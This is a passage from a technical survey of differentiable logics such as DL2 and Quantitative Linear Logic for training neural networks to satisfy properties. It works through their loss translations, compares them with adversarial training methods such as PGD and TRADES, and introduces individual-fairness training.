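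The central theorem of DL2 is that $\mathcal{L}(\varphi)=0$ exactly when the formula $\varphi$ holds. The loss for each comparison is defined to be zero exactly when the comparison holds, and no loss is negative. DL2 translates "and" as a sum, which is zero only if both losses are zero, and "or" as a product, which is zero if at least one of them is. *Taming Differentiable Logics with Coq Formalisation* (2024) gives a computer-checked proof of soundness for the part of the language without negation.

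Suppose a probability $p$ must be either at most 0.05 or at least 0.95. For $p=0.3$ the loss is $(0.3-0.05)\times(0.95-0.3)=0.1625$. Lowering $p$ to 0.1 reduces the loss to 0.0425, and at 0.05 it reaches zero. Gradient descent thus moves $p$ toward the nearer of the two permitted ranges. At $p=0.5$, however, the loss peaks at 0.2025 and its gradient is zero. The theorem guarantees that the constraint is satisfied when the loss is zero, but gradient descent may still fail to reach zero loss.

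Fischer and colleagues argue that their rules give useful gradients more often than older ones. They compare DL2 with Probabilistic Soft Logic, whose truth values run from 0 to 1, on the formula "$x_0=1$ and $x_1=1$". Probabilistic Soft Logic translates this into $\max(x_0+x_1-1,\,0)$, which is flat wherever the two numbers add up to less than 1, so a gradient search that starts at (0.2, 0.2) cannot move. DL2's loss is $|x_0-1|+|x_1-1|$, which is 1.6 at that point and falls as either number rises toward 1.

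The rules also make the loss depend on how a condition is written. Writing the same condition twice doubles its loss without changing its meaning. The loss also depends on the units of the quantities compared. Flinkow and colleagues (2023) point out that $21 \le 20$ gives a loss of 1 and $21000 \le 20000$ a loss of 1000, although the relative violation is the same. Both effects are consistent with the theorem, but they change how strongly one part of a formula influences training compared with another part or with the prediction loss. Later logics change these translation rules.

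### From "for all" to an optimizer and an adversary

A formula with "for all" needs one more step. Let $x$ stand for one or more training examples, $z$ for the variable that ranges over a set $A$, and $\varphi(x,z,\theta)$ for the condition. The aim, as before, is to make the condition hold for every $z$ on as many examples as possible:

$$\max_\theta \Pr_x\big[\forall z\in A.\;\varphi(x,z,\theta)\big]$$

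Now assume a search that always returns a counterexample $z^*(x,\theta)$ when one exists. The condition then holds for every $z$ exactly when it holds at $z^*$, so the "for all" disappears:

$$\max_\theta \Pr_x\big[\varphi(x,z^*(x,\theta),\theta)\big]$$

This leaves two tasks. An adversary looks for counterexamples to the current network, and an optimizer changes the weights so that the condition holds at the inputs the adversary supplies. Both work with translated losses. By the theorem, $\mathcal{L}(\neg\varphi)$ is zero exactly at a counterexample, so the adversary minimizes the loss of the negated condition while the optimizer minimizes the loss of the condition itself:

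$$z^*=\arg\min_{z\in A}\mathcal{L}(\neg\varphi)(x,z,\theta)\qquad\qquad \min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathcal{L}(\varphi)(x,z^*,\theta)\big]$$

An example shows why DL2 lowers the loss of the negation instead of raising the loss of the condition. Suppose the condition is that class 7 scores at least as high as class 1, and their scores at the starting image are 5 and 2 respectively. The loss of the condition is zero there and at all nearby images, so its gradient gives the search no direction. The loss of the negation is 3, and lowering it moves the search toward images where class 7's lead is smaller. Once class 1 overtakes class 7, that loss is zero and there is nothing left to minimize, even if other images in the region violate the condition by more. DL2's adversary therefore looks for any counterexample, whereas the inner maximization in adversarial training looks for the input with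 the highest loss.

### Keeping the search inside the region

In principle, the precondition can go into the formula along with everything else. For robustness, the whole formula might be "if $z$ is within epsilon of $x$, then the correct class's score exceeds $\delta$". The negation says that $z$ is within epsilon of $x$ and the score is at most $\delta$, which translates to

$$\max(0,\;\|x-z\|_\infty-\epsilon)\;+\;\max(0,\;\text{score}_y(z)-\delta)$$

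where $\|x-z\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any pixel. Fischer and colleagues found this sum hard to minimize because its two terms have different magnitudes. With pixels on a scale from 0 to 1, the first term can never exceed 1, while the second may be 10 or more. A search that leaves the region by 0.2 and lowers the score by 5 improves the total by 4.8, although the resulting image is no counterexample at all. Gradient methods tend to reduce one term greedily and neglect the other.

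Their solution is to take the condition on $z$ out of the formula wherever it describes a convex set with an efficient projection. (A set is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points.) Epsilon-balls and line segments qualify. With $B$ for that set and $\psi$ for what remains of the negated formula, the adversary solves

$$z^*=\arg\min_{z\in B}\mathcal{L}(\psi)(x,z,\theta)$$

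with PGD. This separates the precondition, which the projection enforces exactly, from the postcondition, which the loss measures. Conditions on $z$ that don't describe such a set stay in the loss, along with the scaling problem.

The full training procedure, which the paper calls Algorithm 1, is short.

1. Extract the convex set $B$ and the remaining formula $\psi$ from the property.
2. Draw a small batch of training examples.
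3. For each example $x$, run PGD inside $B$ to find a $z^*$ that approximately minimizes $\mathcal{L}(\psi)$, with the weights fixed.
4. Hold $z^*$ fixed and take a gradient step on the weights to lower $\mathcal{L}(\varphi)(x,z^*,\theta)$.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until training ends.

In their experiments, Fischer and colleagues added the cross-entropy on the original examples to the loss in step 4 whenever labels were available. If the search finds no counterexample, the logical loss is zero and only the cross-entropy changes the weights. For a property without a "for all" variable, training skips step 3 and applies the loss directly to the training examples.

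### Results for properties over regions

Fischer and colleagues trained networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale images of clothing) and CIFAR-10. They call properties with a "for all" variable "global", although the regions in these experiments depend on individual training images. The table gives percentages after ordinary training and after training with DL2. Constraint accuracy in the table is the measure tested by attacks.

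| Property | Dataset | Prediction accuracy | Constraint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | MNIST | 99.56 → 99.60 | 0.00 → 99.96 |
| | Fashion-MNIST | 92.56 → 92.93 | 0.00 → 99.91 |
| | CIFAR-10 | 92.18 → 92.18 | 0.00 → 99.95 |
| Lipschitz | MNIST | 99.62 → 99.56 | 0.00 → 100.00 |
| | Fashion-MNIST | 92.79 → 81.10 | 0.00 → 98.64 |
| | CIFAR-10 | 92.11 → 92.05 | 0.00 → 99.55 |
| Class similarity | CIFAR-10 | 91.89 → 88.99 | 50.47 → 99.42 |
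| Line segment | MNIST | 98.27 → 97.60 | 17.58 → 42.19 |
| | Fashion-MNIST | 88.58 → 87.77 | 21.24 → 53.16 |

The robustness property requires the logarithm of the correct class's probability to stay above a threshold $\delta$ while each pixel changes by up to 0.3. Constraint accuracy rises from 0% to more than 99.9% on all three datasets, but this result is hard to interpret. The paper lists $\delta$ as 0.52, although the logarithm of a probability can never exceed zero. With a minus sign, the threshold would correspond to a probability of about 0.59. Every test image that satisfied the property would then also be classified correctly, since the region includes the original image, so constraint accuracy could not exceed prediction accuracy. But on CIFAR-10, the paper reports a constraint accuracy of 99.95% and a prediction accuracy of 92.18%.

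Either the real threshold was much lower, the evaluation missed violations, or it used something other than the test labels. The best CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench classifies 73.71% of images correctly under changes about a tenth as large, which is another reason not to read the 99.95% as robust accuracy.

The Lipschitz property involves two moving inputs. For training images $x$ and $x'$, it requires

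$$\|f(z)-f(z')\|_2 < L\,\|z-z'\|_2$$

for every $z$ in the epsilon-ball around $x$ and every $z'$ in the one around $x'$, where $f$ gives the class scores. The adversary has to search both balls at once. Constraint accuracy rose from zero to at least 98.64% on every dataset, but on Fashion-MNIST the network lost 11.69 points of prediction accuracy. The strictness of the bound alone does not explain this, because the MNIST network had to meet a tighter one ($L=0.1$ instead of 0.3) and lost only 0.06 points. Fischer and colleagues attribute the general decline in prediction accuracy to a conflict between robustness and ordinary accuracy that other researchers had reported.

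The class-similarity property encodes knowledge about what the classes mean. For example, an image of a car must get a higher score for "truck" than for "dog", and four similar rules cover deer, planes, dogs and cats. An ordinarily trained network satisfied these rules 93.67% of the time on unaltered images, but only 50.47% of the time when they had to hold throughout an epsilon-ball around each image. The second test also required a wider margin between the two scores (1.0 instead of 0.01), so searching the ball for violations accounts for only part of the difference. Training with this search raised the 50.47% to 99.42% and lowered prediction accuracy by 2.9 points.

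DL2 did worst on the line-segment property, which requires the prediction to change gradually along the straight line between two nearby images with different labels. Three quarters of the way toward the second image, for example, the predicted probabilities should be close to one quarter of the first image's probabilities plus three quarters of the second's. Straight lines between raw images pass through meaningless blends, so Fischer and colleagues first compressed each image to 40 numbers. They left out CIFAR-10 because ordinary training on its compressed images gave poor accuracy.

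Training more than doubled constraint accuracy, but only to 42.19% and 53.16%. The requirement was achievable, since closeness meant a cross-entropy below 1.5 and a prediction split evenly between two classes has a cross-entropy of 0.69 with itself. The logical loss had a weight of 0.01, compared with 0.1 or 0.2 for the other properties in the table, and the search took only five steps. Either may have limited the result, but the paper contains no experiment that varies them.

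### Properties as a substitute for labels

DL2 also covers properties that involve no region. In these experiments the formula supplies information that the labels do not.

CIFAR-100 has 100 classes of images, which fall into 20 groups. "Baby", "boy", "girl", "man" and "woman" form the group "people", for example. Fischer and colleagues required the total probability of each group to be close to 0 or close to 1:

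$$(p_{\text{people}}<\epsilon \;\text{ or }\; p_{\text{people}}>1-\epsilon)\;\text{ and }\;\dots\;\text{ and }\;(p_{\text{trees}}<\epsilon \;\text{ or }\; p_{\text{trees}}>1-\epsilon)$$

A network can then split its probability between "boy" and "man" but not between "boy" and "bicycle". The formula does not mention the correct class, so it also applies to unlabelled images. The team used labels for 20% of the data, applied the formula to another 60% without labels, and kept the rest for validation. The share of test images that satisfied the formula rose from 74.80% to 90.85%, and prediction accuracy rose from 45.20% to 47.40%. The gain in accuracy is small, and the paper does not report how much the results vary between runs.

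Flinkow and colleagues tried the same kind of formula on German traffic signs in 2023, with groups such as speed limits. Satisfaction of the formula rose from 49.97% to 77.25%, but accuracy fell from 89.93% to 88.16%. They trained with labels for 90% of the dataset, a tenth of which were deliberately wrong, so the network needed extra information far less than in the CIFAR-100 experiment. A network also satisfies the formula when it is confident about the wrong group.

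In the shortest-path experiment, a formula replaced the labels completely. The input was a network of 15 points, some joined by links, and the output was the smallest number of links between a fixed source and each point. The formula requires predicted distances in which the source has distance 0, no distance is negative, linked points differ by at most 1, and every point other than the source is exactly one step farther than some neighbour.

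Only the true distances satisfy all of this. From any point, one can keep moving to a neighbour one step nearer until reaching the source, so $d(v)$ is the length of an actual route. No shorter route can exist, because the distance rises by at most 1 per link. After training on 300 random graphs, the network had a mean squared error of 0.1030 on new graphs. A network trained with the correct distances reached 0.0895, and predicting 1 for every point gave 0.6680.

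This success depends on a formula that determines the answer. The class-group formula can be satisfied by any choice of group, which may be why it helped much less.

### The cost of the search and the strength of the evidence

Fischer and colleagues report that training with a property roughly doubles the time per epoch (one pass through the training data) if the property needs no search, and multiplies it by roughly 10 if it needs one. Their detailed timings vary more widely. For CIFAR-10 robustness, with 7 PGD steps, an epoch took 419 seconds instead of 41. For MNIST robustness, with 50 steps, it took 866 seconds instead of 14, about 61 times as long. At that rate, the 200 epochs of training take two days instead of 47 minutes.

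The figures for properties over regions come from attacks, and Fischer and colleagues did not run a verifier on the trained networks. A failed search for a violation does not prove that none exists, as their experiments with DL2's query language illustrate. In this language, a user can ask for an input with given features, such as an image that the network labels "truck" but that is close to a certain photograph of a deer. DL2 translates the query into a loss in the same way that it translates a training property, and an optimizer tries to bring the loss to zero within two minutes. Most queries succeeded. But when the team asked for images close to a given photograph that two large ImageNet classifiers labelled differently, all ten attempts ran out of time. Fischer and colleagues say they do not know whether the unsolved queries have solutions.

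Every input region in DL2's 2019 experiments was either a small ball around an image from the dataset or a line between two such images. The class-similarity and line-segment formulas, however, constrain the output in ways that ordinary robustness does not. Flinkow and colleagues (2023) repeat an objection from earlier work that the reliance on PGD limits DL2's "for all" to robustness properties. This is too strong a claim about the postcondition, but closer to the truth about the input regions.

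## When a logical loss is the same as adversarial training, and when it is not

Fischer and colleagues write that adversarial training enforces one specific constraint and that DL2 can express it, but they give no derivation. A calculation from their rules shows that a logical loss can exactly equal the adversarial training loss. This equality does not cover DL2's search for counterexamples, and many other properties have no equivalent in adversarial training. The reductions below are calculated from the published rules, not taken from the papers, except for steps with a named source.

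### A threshold on the correct class's probability

Take the property that the logarithm of the correct class's probability stays at or above a threshold $d$ throughout the epsilon-ball:

$$\forall z\in R(x).\;\; \log p_y(z)\ge d$$

DL2 turns "$t\le t'$" into $\max(t-t',0)$. The cross-entropy is $L=-\log p_y$, so the loss of this comparison is

$$\max\big(0,\; d-\log p_y(z)\big)=\max\big(0,\; L(z)+d\big)$$

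Cross-entropy is never negative, so at $d=0$ the outer maximum has no effect and the logical loss equals the cross-entropy. If the inner search maximizes this loss over the epsilon-ball, the logical term is the objective of Mądry and colleagues. The corresponding property requires a probability of exactly 1 for the correct class, which no network with finite scores can reach, so adversarial training can only bring the network closer to satisfying it.

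A negative $d$ adds a probability cutoff above which the logical loss is zero. Casadio, Daggitt and colleagues (2021), in *Property-driven Training*, read DL2's threshold of 0.52 as a probability, which makes $d=\log 0.52\approx-0.654$. If the correct class has a probability of 0.3, the cross-entropy is 1.204 and the logical loss is 0.550, with the same gradient. At a probability of 0.9, the cross-entropy is 0.105 and still has a gradient, but the logical loss and its gradient are zero. The cutoff does not change which input is worst as long as some input violates the property. With a full search, the result is adversarial training in which an example contributes no gradient once its worst input satisfies the property.

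Casadio and colleagues arrive at the same loss differently. They treat adversarial training as training for the property that the output stays within $\delta$ of the correct label, as measured by the prediction loss. For cross-entropy, $L\le\delta$ is equivalent to $p_y\ge e^{-\delta}$, so this is the threshold property with $d=-\delta$.

The equivalence depends on using probabilities. Flinkow and colleagues (2026) instead put the threshold on the correct class's raw score, and note that this does not prevent the label from changing. A network can meet such a threshold by adding the same constant to all its scores, which leaves every probability unchanged. This might explain why DL2's reported constraint accuracy on CIFAR-10 was higher than its prediction accuracy, if the experiments applied the threshold to raw scores, but the paper specifies log-probabilities, so this is only a conjecture.

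### Maximizing a property's loss or minimizing its negation's

DL2's adversary does not maximize the loss of the property. It minimizes the loss of the negation, which here is "$\log p_y(z)<d$":

$$\max\big(0,\;\log p_y(z)-d\big)=\max\big(0,\;-d-L(z)\big)$$

(The strict inequality adds a constant when the two sides are equal, which does not affect gradients.) With the threshold at a probability of 0.52, the possible searches compare as follows.

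| Search | Value at $p_y=0.9$, where the property holds | Value at $p_y=0.3$, where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Maximize the cross-entropy | 0.105, with a gradient | 1.204, with a gradient |
| Maximize the property's DL2 loss | 0, no gradient | 0.550, with a gradient |
| Minimize the negation's DL2 loss | 0.549, with a gradient | 0, no gradient |

As the example with classes 7 and 1 showed, the property's own loss gives the search no direction to follow at inputs where the property already holds. Flinkow and colleagues (2026) suggest this as one reason DL2 did worse than some other logics in their experiments.

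Until the search finds a violation, lowering $-d-L$ is the same as raising $L$, so DL2's adversary and ordinary PGD visit exactly the same points if they have the same start and step size. PGD uses only the sign of each coordinate of the gradient. If $g$ is a function with a positive slope, then

$$\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_z\, g(L(z))\big)=\operatorname{sign}\big(g'(L(z))\,\nabla_z L(z)\big)=\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_z L(z)\big)$$

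Applying any such transformation to the loss therefore leaves the search unchanged. For example, maximizing $-\log p_y$ and maximizing $1-p_y$ produce the same steps.

Weight updates do not share this property, since they depend on the size of the gradient. The gradient of $1-p_y$ is $p_y$ times the gradient of the cross-entropy. At an input where the correct class has a probability of 0.01, training with $1-p_y$ therefore gives only a hundredth of the cross-entropy gradient, even though such inputs most need correction.

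DL2's adversary stops once the probability falls below the threshold, while ordinary PGD continues toward inputs with a higher loss. The optimizer then lowers $L+d$ at the input the adversary found. This loss may be tiny, because the search stopped just past the threshold, but its gradient is the full gradient of the cross-entropy at that input. If the search finds no violation, the logical term contributes nothing, whereas adversarial training would still lower the loss at the worst input it found.

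Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, proposed a very similar search as a training method in its own right. Their "friendly" adversarial training runs PGD on the cross-entropy and stops a chosen number of steps after it first finds a misclassified input. If that number is zero, the search ends at that input, and if it is as large as the step limit, the method becomes ordinary PGD training.

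They argue that inputs with the highest loss can lie deep among the examples of another class, where they are very hard to fit. To illustrate this, they trained a small network on two CIFAR-10 classes and plotted its internal values. After 20 steps of PGD, the two classes were heavily mixed, but stopping at the first misclassification kept them mostly apart. They report that friendly training gave higher accuracy on unaltered images and competitive accuracy under attack.

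This is some evidence that DL2's early stop is not necessarily a defect. The evidence is indirect because friendly training stops when the label changes, not at a probability threshold as DL2 does. Friendly training also still updates the weights when the search finds no misclassified input, using the highest-loss input it reached.

At $d=0$, the logical loss equals the cross-entropy, but DL2's own adversary never leaves its starting point. The property's negation is then "the probability is below 1", which is true of every input, so its loss is zero everywhere and gives the adversary no direction to move. The logical term is therefore the cross-entropy at the starting point. DL2's language can express the loss of adversarial training, but to reproduce adversarial training, its published training algorithm would need an adversary that maximizes the property's loss.

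The conflict between the two searches comes from cutting off the loss at zero. In the Quantitative Linear Logic (QLL) of Flinkow and colleagues (2026), losses can be negative and "not" reverses the sign, so minimizing the loss of a property's negation is the same as maximizing the loss of the property.

### The correct class scores highest

A probability threshold above one half guarantees the correct label, but it also rules out many inputs that the network classifies correctly with less confidence. A weaker property requires only that the correct class have the highest score throughout the region. Casadio and colleagues say that a logical loss cannot express this, because argmax, the operation that picks the highest-scoring class, is not differentiable. But a formula can avoid argmax by comparing the scores directly, as Fischer and colleagues do in DL2's query language, where "the label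 is $y$" means that class $y$ has a higher score than every other class.

Let $v_k=s_k-s_y$ be the amount by which rival class $k$ outscores the correct class. The property requires every $v_k$ to be at most zero, and the loss depends on how the logic translates "and". In the table, the correct class comes first in each list of scores.

| Translation of "and" | Loss | Scores (2.0, 2.5, 1.0) | Scores (2.0, 1.9, 1.0) | Scores (2.0, 2.5, 3.0) |
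|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, as in DL2 | $\sum_{k\ne y}\max(0,v_k)$ | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Maximum | $\max(0,\max_{k\ne y}v_k)$ | 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Log-sum-exp | $\log\big(1+\sum_{k\ne y}e^{v_k}\big)$ | 1.104 | 0.821 | 1.680 |

The sum is a multi-class hinge loss with a required margin of zero. The maximum, without its cutoff at zero, is the margin that Carlini and Wagner used in their attack in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. The log-sum-exp is the cross-entropy:

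$$-\log\frac{e^{s_y}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}=\log\sum_k e^{s_k-s_y}=\log\Big(1+\sum_{k\ne y}e^{v_k}\Big)$$

The 1 comes from comparing the correct class with itself. The logical term is again the objective of Mądry and colleagues when "and" is translated this way, the search maximizes the loss, and the region is an epsilon-ball. A network can satisfy this property, unlike the earlier one.

The column for (2.0, 1.9, 1.0) shows why the choice matters for training. The correct class leads by only 0.1, so a small change to the weights or the input could overturn the label. The hinge sum and its gradient are both zero there. The cross-entropy is 0.821, since the correct class has a probability of only 0.44, and its gradient is nonzero, so training continues to widen the lead. Part of this difference comes from how the property is written. If it required a lead of at least 1, the hinge sum would be 0.9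 at the same scores.

With three or more classes, DL2's adversary no longer follows the same path as ordinary PGD, even before the first violation. The negation is "some rival scores higher than the correct class", and DL2 translates "or" as a product. If the scores are (2.0, 1.9, 1.0) and the first class is correct, the negation's loss is the product of that class's leads over its two rivals, $0.1\times1.0=0.1$. The gradient of this loss puts ten times as much weight on closing the smaller lead as on closing the larger one. For cross-entropy the ratio is about 2.5, so the two searches can step in different directions.

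### A check against Quantitative Linear Logic

An appendix to the 2026 QLL paper contains a formula against which to check the log-sum-exp case. In QLL, lower values are truer, and the implication $a\multimap b$ has the value $b-a$. For "and", Flinkow and colleagues (2026) use

$$a\cap^p b=\frac1p\log\big(e^{pa}+e^{pb}\big)$$

which approaches $\max(a,b)$ as the hardness $p$ grows. They write classification robustness as

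$$\bigwedge_c\Big(\hat y_c\multimap\bigwedge_i\,(y_c\multimap y_i)\Big)$$

where $\hat y_c$ stands for the label's entry for class $c$ and $y_i$ for the network's score for class $i$. The innermost implication has the value $s_i-s_c$. Joining these values over all classes $i$ gives

$$\frac1p\log\sum_i e^{p(s_i-s_c)}$$

The outer part of the formula has to select the correct class. In Capucci and colleagues' sign convention, the label enters as $-\log\hat y_c$, which is 0 for the correct class and $+\infty$ for every other. Subtracting this term leaves the correct class's value unchanged and turns every other value into $-\infty$, which adds nothing to the outer "and". The whole formula therefore equals the cross-entropy at $p=1$.

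The result relies on the formula's inclusion of $i=c$, the comparison of the correct class with itself. Without it, the loss at $p=1$ would be

$$\log\sum_{i\ne y}e^{s_i-s_y}=\log\frac{1-p_y}{p_y}=\log\big(e^{L}-1\big)$$

This loss is an increasing function of the cross-entropy, so signed PGD would take the same steps with either. The weight updates would differ, because the gradient of this loss is $1/(1-p_y)$ times that of the cross-entropy. If the correct class has a probability of 0.99, the gradient would be 100 times as large, so training would give much more weight to inputs that are already safe.

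At other values of $p$, the loss is the cross-entropy computed from scores multiplied by $p$, with the result divided by $p$. With $p=5$, which Flinkow and colleagues (2026) used for this property on MNIST, the losses for (2.0, 2.5, 1.0) and (2.0, 1.9, 1.0) are 0.516 and 0.096. These are close to the values of 0.5 and 0 that the maximum gives, but the gradient does not vanish. For this property, QLL's logical term is therefore adversarial training with rescaled scores.

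Cross-entropy also has a logical meaning in this theory. Capucci and colleagues define the degree to which a network satisfies a formula as $e^{-\text{loss}}$. For classification robustness at $p=1$, this gives $e^{-L}=p_y$, so the degree of satisfaction at an input is the probability the network assigns to the correct class.

Under the same rules, another formula in the appendix has a sign error. Flinkow and colleagues (2026) write the requirement that the correct class's score be at least $\delta$ as $\delta\multimap y_c$, which has the value $s_c-\delta$, so minimizing it would lower that score. The reverse order, $y_c\multimap\delta$, gives the intended $\delta-s_c$. With QLL, the verifier proved the intended property for 93.4% of the MNIST images it checked, so the error is probably in the printed formula, not the code.

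### Limits on how far the output moves

The reductions so far use a label. A property that limits the output's movement compares two outputs of the same network instead. Flinkow and colleagues (2025) apply DL2's rule to it and obtain

$$\max\big(0,\;\|f(x)-f(x')\|-\delta\big)$$

If the KL divergence between the two lists of class probabilities replaces the distance, the loss at $\delta=0$ is the divergence itself, because the divergence is never negative. Adding the cross-entropy on the original image gives the TRADES objective. If the weight update treats the output at the original input as a constant, the result is instead the objective of virtual adversarial training.

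With a positive $\delta$, the penalty resembles these methods but counts only the divergence above $\delta$. In the earlier linear example, the attack moved the probability from 0.881 to 0.690, a divergence of about 0.101. The logical loss is 0.051 if $\delta = 0.05$. If $\delta = 0.2$, it is zero, whereas TRADES would still penalize the change.

The allowance $\delta$ also affects the adversary's search. The gradient of the divergence is zero at the original input, so TRADES starts from a slightly different point. If the adversary maximizes the thresholded loss, the gradient is zero wherever the divergence is below $\delta$, and adding a little noise to the starting point may not be enough to leave that region. Minimizing the negation's loss avoids this larger flat region, but the search must still start away from the original input.

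In DL2's 2019 experiments on MNIST, Fischer and colleagues required this divergence between the outputs to stay below 2.9 for any two training images closer than 7.8 in straight-line distance. Training needed no inner search for this property, so it was not a version of TRADES, despite the similar formula.

### Keeping or replacing the loss on the original data

Even when the logical term equals the adversarial loss, the full training objective can differ. Mądry and colleagues replaced the loss on the original images with the loss on attacked ones, while Fischer and colleagues added the logical loss to the ordinary cross-entropy. At $d=0$ and with a maximizing adversary, the objective of Fischer and colleagues is therefore closer to that of Goodfellow and colleagues, who averaged the losses on original and attacked images but used a weaker search to find the attacks.

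As a control, Casadio and colleagues used the cross-entropy at the attacked input as the "constraint loss", with a weight of 0.2, and kept the ordinary loss at full weight. The table gives percentage accuracy on unaltered test images from Fashion-MNIST and a ten-class set of German traffic signs.

| Training objective | Fashion-MNIST | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss only | 88.2 | 92.4 |
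| Adversarial loss only | 85.1 | 83.5 |
| Ordinary loss + 0.2 × adversarial cross-entropy | 87.6 | 92.4 |
| Ordinary loss + 0.2 × DL2 loss for limited output movement | 88.2 | 93.3 |

Replacing the ordinary loss with the adversarial cross-entropy lowered accuracy on the traffic signs by 8.9 points, but adding the adversarial cross-entropy to the ordinary loss did not lower it. Most of DL2's apparent advantage over adversarial training in the table therefore comes from keeping the ordinary loss and giving the attacked inputs a low weight, not from logic. The experiment does not separate the effects of these two changes.

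Networks trained with the DL2 loss generally withstood attacks on the output-movement property better than those trained with the added cross-entropy, and almost as well as those trained with the adversarial loss alone. This comparison somewhat favours the DL2 loss, because the attacks tested the same property that loss encodes.

Casadio and colleagues also point out that a logical loss containing the correct label rewards accuracy as well as robustness, so it penalizes a network that gives the same wrong answer throughout a region. They prefer to compare the output with the network's output at the original input, so that the two weights in the objective control accuracy and robustness separately. In the reductions above, only the limit on output movement makes this comparison.

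The weights of the loss terms can matter as much as the formula. Flinkow and colleagues (2026) recompute the weight of the logical term during training so that its gradient is half as large as that of the prediction loss. The factor $1/p$ in QLL's loss therefore has no effect, but the networks are also trained with a different mix of gradients from the one Mądry and colleagues used.

### Properties that label-based training cannot express

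Adjusting a threshold or a weight does not turn every logical loss into PGD training with labels. The aircraft property is a good example. As Flinkow and colleagues (2025) write it, the score for "clear of conflict" must be lower than the score for weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right, so that it is never the worst advice. To use adversarial training, an engineer would have to choose one of these four as the label for the whole box of inputs. The disjunction is less strict, because a different piece of advice may be the worst at each point:

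$$(\forall x.\,A(x))\lor(\forall x.\,B(x))\;\;\Rightarrow\;\;\forall x.\,\big(A(x)\lor B(x)\big)$$

but the reverse does not hold. DL2 multiplies the violations. If "clear of conflict" exceeds the other four scores by 2, 1, 0.5 and 3, the loss is 3. Its gradient is six times as strong for the gap of 0.5 as for the gap of 3, so training works mainly on the comparison that is nearest to being satisfied. At another input in the box, this may be a different comparison.

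Label-based training also cannot enforce relations among the classes. DL2's class-similarity property requires that an image of a car get a higher score for "truck" than for "dog". Cross-entropy on a car image lowers both scores relative to the score for "car", and it pushes harder on the higher one. When "truck" is ahead of "dog", the gradient therefore tends to narrow the required gap. A network could classify every car image correctly throughout the image's epsilon-ball and still violate the property at every point.

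Some relations do not refer to the correct label. Flinkow and colleagues (2026) photographed dice with three visible faces and trained networks to recognize which faces were showing. They required the network to predict exactly one face from each opposite pair, because two opposite faces are never visible together. This formula excludes impossible answers but does not specify which possible answer is correct. Properties can also link outputs to inputs in tasks without classes. For a network that generates images of galaxies, Fischer and colleagues suggest requiring the total brightness of the output to equal that of the input.

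Changing the region is a smaller extension. For a hyper-rectangle, the only change to PGD is to replace the limits $x_i-\epsilon$ and $x_i+\epsilon$ with the box's own bounds. If every point in the box had the same correct label, ordinary adversarial training could use this search without any logic. The logical loss adds a way to train on a box when no single label is correct.

The method of Flinkow and colleagues (2025) is also more restricted in the regions it can handle than in the postconditions. They translate "or" in the precondition as a union of boxes and "not" as a complement. Neither result is generally a box, so clipping each coordinate to one pair of bounds is not enough. They note that some conditions for their drone controller made the bounds on one input depend on another input, which a box cannot represent.

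Properties in which several inputs vary need a different search from label-based PGD, which varies one input and compares the network's output with a fixed label. In DL2's Lipschitz property, two inputs vary at once. The fairness property for loan applications concerns two applicants, neither of whom has to be in the training data. TRADES compares two outputs, but one of them is always the output for the original image.

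### Better gradients for the same property

A logical loss makes it possible to train a network toward properties that labels cannot express. For classification robustness, adversarial training already has a suitable loss, so a logic can only help by providing a better gradient, search or balance of weights.

Capucci and colleagues base their case for QLL partly on this second kind of benefit. They object that DL2's main theorem covers only a loss of exactly zero, which they say never occurs in practice, and that it does not explain why a lower loss should mean better satisfaction. The second objection is sound, but the first is too strong, because DL2's hinge loss is exactly zero at (2.0, 1.9, 1.0) and at any other input where the correct class leads. In practice, the problem is that a lead of any size brings the loss to zero, and the loss then stops training the network at that input.

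Neither cross-entropy nor adversarial training has this weakness. Flinkow and colleagues (2026) found that QLL produced far more verifiably robust MNIST classifiers than DL2. For classification robustness, comparing QLL with DL2 largely means comparing a smooth, cross-entropy-like loss with a hinge loss. Their baseline was ordinary training without attacks, so the experiment does not show whether QLL improves on adversarial training with the same search and weights.

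## Individual fairness from 2020: searching for similar people who are treated differently

An epsilon-ball around an image contains only slightly altered versions of it. A fairness property can cover much larger changes, such as a different sex or race, as long as they shouldn't affect the decision. Around 2020, researchers adapted adversarial training and DL2 to search for such changes.

### Similar people, similar outcomes

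The property comes from Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, who define fairness by the principle that people who are similar with respect to a task should receive similar outcomes. Their classifier $M$ gives each person a probability distribution over outcomes, such as a 70% chance of a loan. A metric $d$ measures how different two people are for the task at hand, and $D$ measures how different their outcome distributions are. Individual fairness requires

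$$D(M(x),M(x'))\le d(x,x')\quad\text{for all } x,x'$$

If two loan applicants are at distance 0.05 and $D$ is the usual statistical distance, their chances of getting the loan may differ by at most five percentage points. A classifier that treats everyone alike meets this condition, so Dwork and colleagues look for the most useful classifier that meets it. A linear program can find it for a fixed list of people. A neural network also has to handle people who are not on the list, which makes the condition a property over infinitely many inputs. The precondition is that two people are similar, and the postcondition is that their outputs are close, as in output-distance robustness.

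Group fairness compares averages instead. One version, statistical parity, requires that the people who receive an outcome have the same demographic make-up as the population. No single pair of people can violate a condition on averages, so there is no region to search for a counterexample. For the same reason, statistical parity protects individuals poorly. Dwork and colleagues describe a firm that satisfies it by deliberately choosing unqualified members of a minority, then cites their poor results to justify future discrimination.

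### How similarity determines the region

Yurochkin, Bower and Sun (2019), in *Training individually fair ML models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness*, turned a similarity metric into an input region for adversarial training. Their method, SenSR, starts from a set of sensitive directions, along which inputs may move freely. With $P$ for the projection onto those directions and $I$ for the identity matrix, the metric is

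$$d(x,x')^2=(x-x')^\top(I-P)(x-x')$$

Suppose the input has two coordinates and only the first is sensitive. The points (0, 0) and (10, 0) are then at distance 0, while (0, 0) and (0, 0.1) are at distance 0.1. The points within 0.1 of (0, 0) form a band 0.2 wide that extends along the first axis as far as the input domain does. A ball of radius 0.1 would miss almost all of this band. A ball of radius 10 would reach (10, 0) but also contain people who differ greatly in the second coordinate.

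A sensitive direction can combine several attributes. For Adult, a census dataset used to predict whether someone earns at least $50,000 a year, Yurochkin and colleagues used three directions: gender, race, and the weighted combination of other attributes that best predicts gender. Two people with different occupations and working hours can therefore count as similar if they differ in the way that men and women in the data typically do.

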